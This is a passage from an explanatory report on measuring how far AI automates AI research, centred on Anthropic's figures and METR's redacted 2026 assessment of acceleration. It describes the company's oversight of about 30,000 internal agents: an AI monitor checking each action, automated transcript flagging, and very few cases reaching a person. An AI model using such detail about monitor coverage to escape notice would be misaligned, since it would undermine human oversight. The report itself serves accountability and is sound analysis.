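| Researchers' time | People spend less time doing research tasks and more time instructing AI and checking its output | New company priorities | Partial, mainly on coding |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Funding, the labour market or a change of strategy | Staff records, or LinkedIn for outsiders |
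| Distribution of computing power | The company's own agents use more, compared with its customers | More efficient models or changing demand | Detailed but mostly secret company records, and rough outside estimates |
| Capital share of research spending | Computing takes up a larger share of the budget | Larger training runs, higher prices or waste | Company accounts |
| Human–AI comparison trials | AI alone does better than people or mixed teams | The choice of tasks and participants | A few trials, with limited coverage of research |

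To measure researchers' time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would distinguish doing tasks, such as designing experiments, debugging and analysing results, from supervising AI by writing instructions and reviewing its work. A shift from doing tasks to supervising them is a clearer sign of automation than the share of time spent coding, which can rise or fall as coding gets faster. The software would miss thinking away from the computer, and it couldn't show that an hour of checking takes more concentration than an hour of writing. The closest published figure comes from Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic, where supervisory work more than doubled as a share of interactive sessions, but this doesn't measure how many hours people spent on it.

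Headcount may be a late and misleading signal. Until AI can do everything, the remaining human work tends to become more valuable, because each person's decisions direct more AI labour. A company might therefore hire more researchers while automating most of their former tasks. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking differences in performance, since AI might greatly increase the output of the people who use it best. But this would rely on measures such as commits, salaries or computing budgets, which are themselves proxies.

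Comparing a company's internal and external use of computing power helps to separate automation from growth. Suppose a company's own agents use 5 units of computing power and its customers use 20. If these figures rise to 15 and 60, both have tripled, and the company may simply have grown. If they rise to 15 and 30, internal use has grown from a quarter of customer use to half, which suggests more automation. However, this ratio could also rise because the agents waste more computing power or because the company loses customers.

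Companies track their computing closely because they have to plan for it, but competitors could learn a lot from the figures. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing how much computing they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic did publish some figures covering one week in July 2026. Mint reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. According to Business Today, Anthropic calls these shares conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. The shares measure how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and other research, not how much of the research AI performs.

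The capital share is the cost of computing for research divided by total research spending. A company that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If computing prices rise by half, the share rises to 86% ($1.2 billion out of $1.4 billion) without any automation. If computing prices stay the same but other costs double because researchers demand higher pay, the share falls to 67%, which could hide an increase in automation. The figure is easy to calculate from a company's accounts but hard to interpret without a breakdown of what the computing was for.

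Comparison trials measure what AI could take over, whereas the other four metrics measure what has already happened. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If mixed teams do better than AI alone, people still contribute something, though what they contribute depends on the rules of the trial. If people only review AI's work, for example, the difference shows the value of review. Neither METR's 2025 trial nor RE-Bench included all three groups. Skilled participants are expensive, and they differ between trials, which makes results from different years hard to compare.

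Chan and colleagues warn that a small change in such metrics can accompany a large change in speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of a fixed set of sequential tasks instantly, the whole set can be finished at most ten times as fast, and at 95% the limit is twenty times. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the limit, as does going from 0% to 50%. If choosing the research direction were the only task people still did, automating it might barely change the metrics but remove the main constraint on the pace of research.

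Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves, which makes the figures harder to trust. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that independent organisations help confirm the results, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

### Code review as a measure of attention

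Many companies already have records of code review, which give some information about how people spend their time. The records show how much human attention the code receives, but not how much of the research AI has automated or whether the code is good.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled, but the share with a human comment fell by almost half. If these changes cover the same period, the number with a human comment grew about 1.6-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers grew. Each reviewer was then commenting on about as many pull requests as before, and most of the additional ones got no human comment, as one would expect if reviewers' attention were the scarce resource. The Next Web reports that human code review has also become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

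Review counts overstate attention when people approve changes without reading them, and understate it when the author examined the AI's work closely before opening the pull request. Comment counts are also imprecise, because a comment can be one word or a page of analysis. Time spent reading would be a better measure, and the time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose could record it.

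Anthropic's figures on oversight show how little attention people can give to each AI agent. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Another AI system checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system examined transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 cases a week reached a person.

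Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore examined about one in every one to two million transcripts in this review. People also see agents' work when they use or review it, so this is only part of human oversight. Examining 50 cases could be enough if the automatic filters reliably select the worst ones, in which case the filters' reliability matters far more than the number of people reading.

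### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic produced all the figures in its index itself. In November, METR published a more independent assessment of the company's pace. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also read a non-public version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. It takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

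METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that the company also uses in its own test for a doubling of progress. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

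Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure to newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

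Staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI, and less through fully autonomous contributions. This fits the automation index, where most of the work was at level 3 and none at level 5. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon become more important.

Infobae gives several reasons the estimate could be wrong. The benchmark index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much AI has improved in general. Progress in the base period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the measured factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. However, the estimate may be too low for future years if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

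METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### What readers cannot check

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the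 analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that has called for a slower pace. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping that information secret, and outsiders can't judge how much each reason influenced the decision.

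Even the unredacted evidence wouldn't settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### Self-reported and checked figures

The assessment makes it possible to compare what Anthropic and its staff reported with what an outside organisation concluded from the company's data:

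| Source | Figure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times as productive on average | METR considers them very weak evidence |
| Automation index, August 2026 | AI leads 26% of the work | Planned |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast | METR's later estimate is higher |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress 1.7 times as fast | METR found 1.9 with newer models included |
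| METR's assessment | Progress about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 | Readers can't see most of the evidence |

Redwood Research's formula from earlier allows a rough comparison between the staff's twelvefold figure and METR's doubling, which measure different things. If all of Anthropic's researchers worked 12 times as fast with the same computing power, progress would be about 2.9 times as fast from this cause alone, which is close to the top of METR's range for all causes together. By the same formula, AI's estimated contribution of 1.7 corresponds to people working about 3.5 times as fast. The staff's answers are therefore probably several times too high as a measure of labour acceleration, although the formula is uncertain. METR discounted the polls because people had answered them with little effort, and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

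The company's formal statements erred in the opposite direction. KSL quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Simply reducing self-reported figures therefore won't correct them. Staff may exaggerate how much a tool helps them, while a company whose safety rules depend on a threshold may have reason to interpret ambiguous evidence cautiously. The system card estimates also left out models that existed only inside the company, so the estimates were out of date when published. Still, both 1.7 and METR's 1.9 lie well within METR's confidence interval, and the difference between them is too small to show that either method is better.

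Outside forecasters had been further off. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment and Anthropic's policy, and thought the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish in the following weeks its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

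METR made its own judgment, but it depended on Anthropic for its data. Anthropic built the benchmark index, supplied the scores and employed the people METR interviewed. Giving METR access was still an improvement on the company's earlier reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers had to trust Anthropic's summary of that evidence. The November assessment also requires trust in a summary, but this one comes from METR, whose staff don't work for the company.

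A second group with the same access could show how much the answer depends on METR's interpretation. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in, who are separate from METR's project, could attempt this. If they worked from the raw records, they could also recalculate the automation index with different weights and check whether it stays near 26%.
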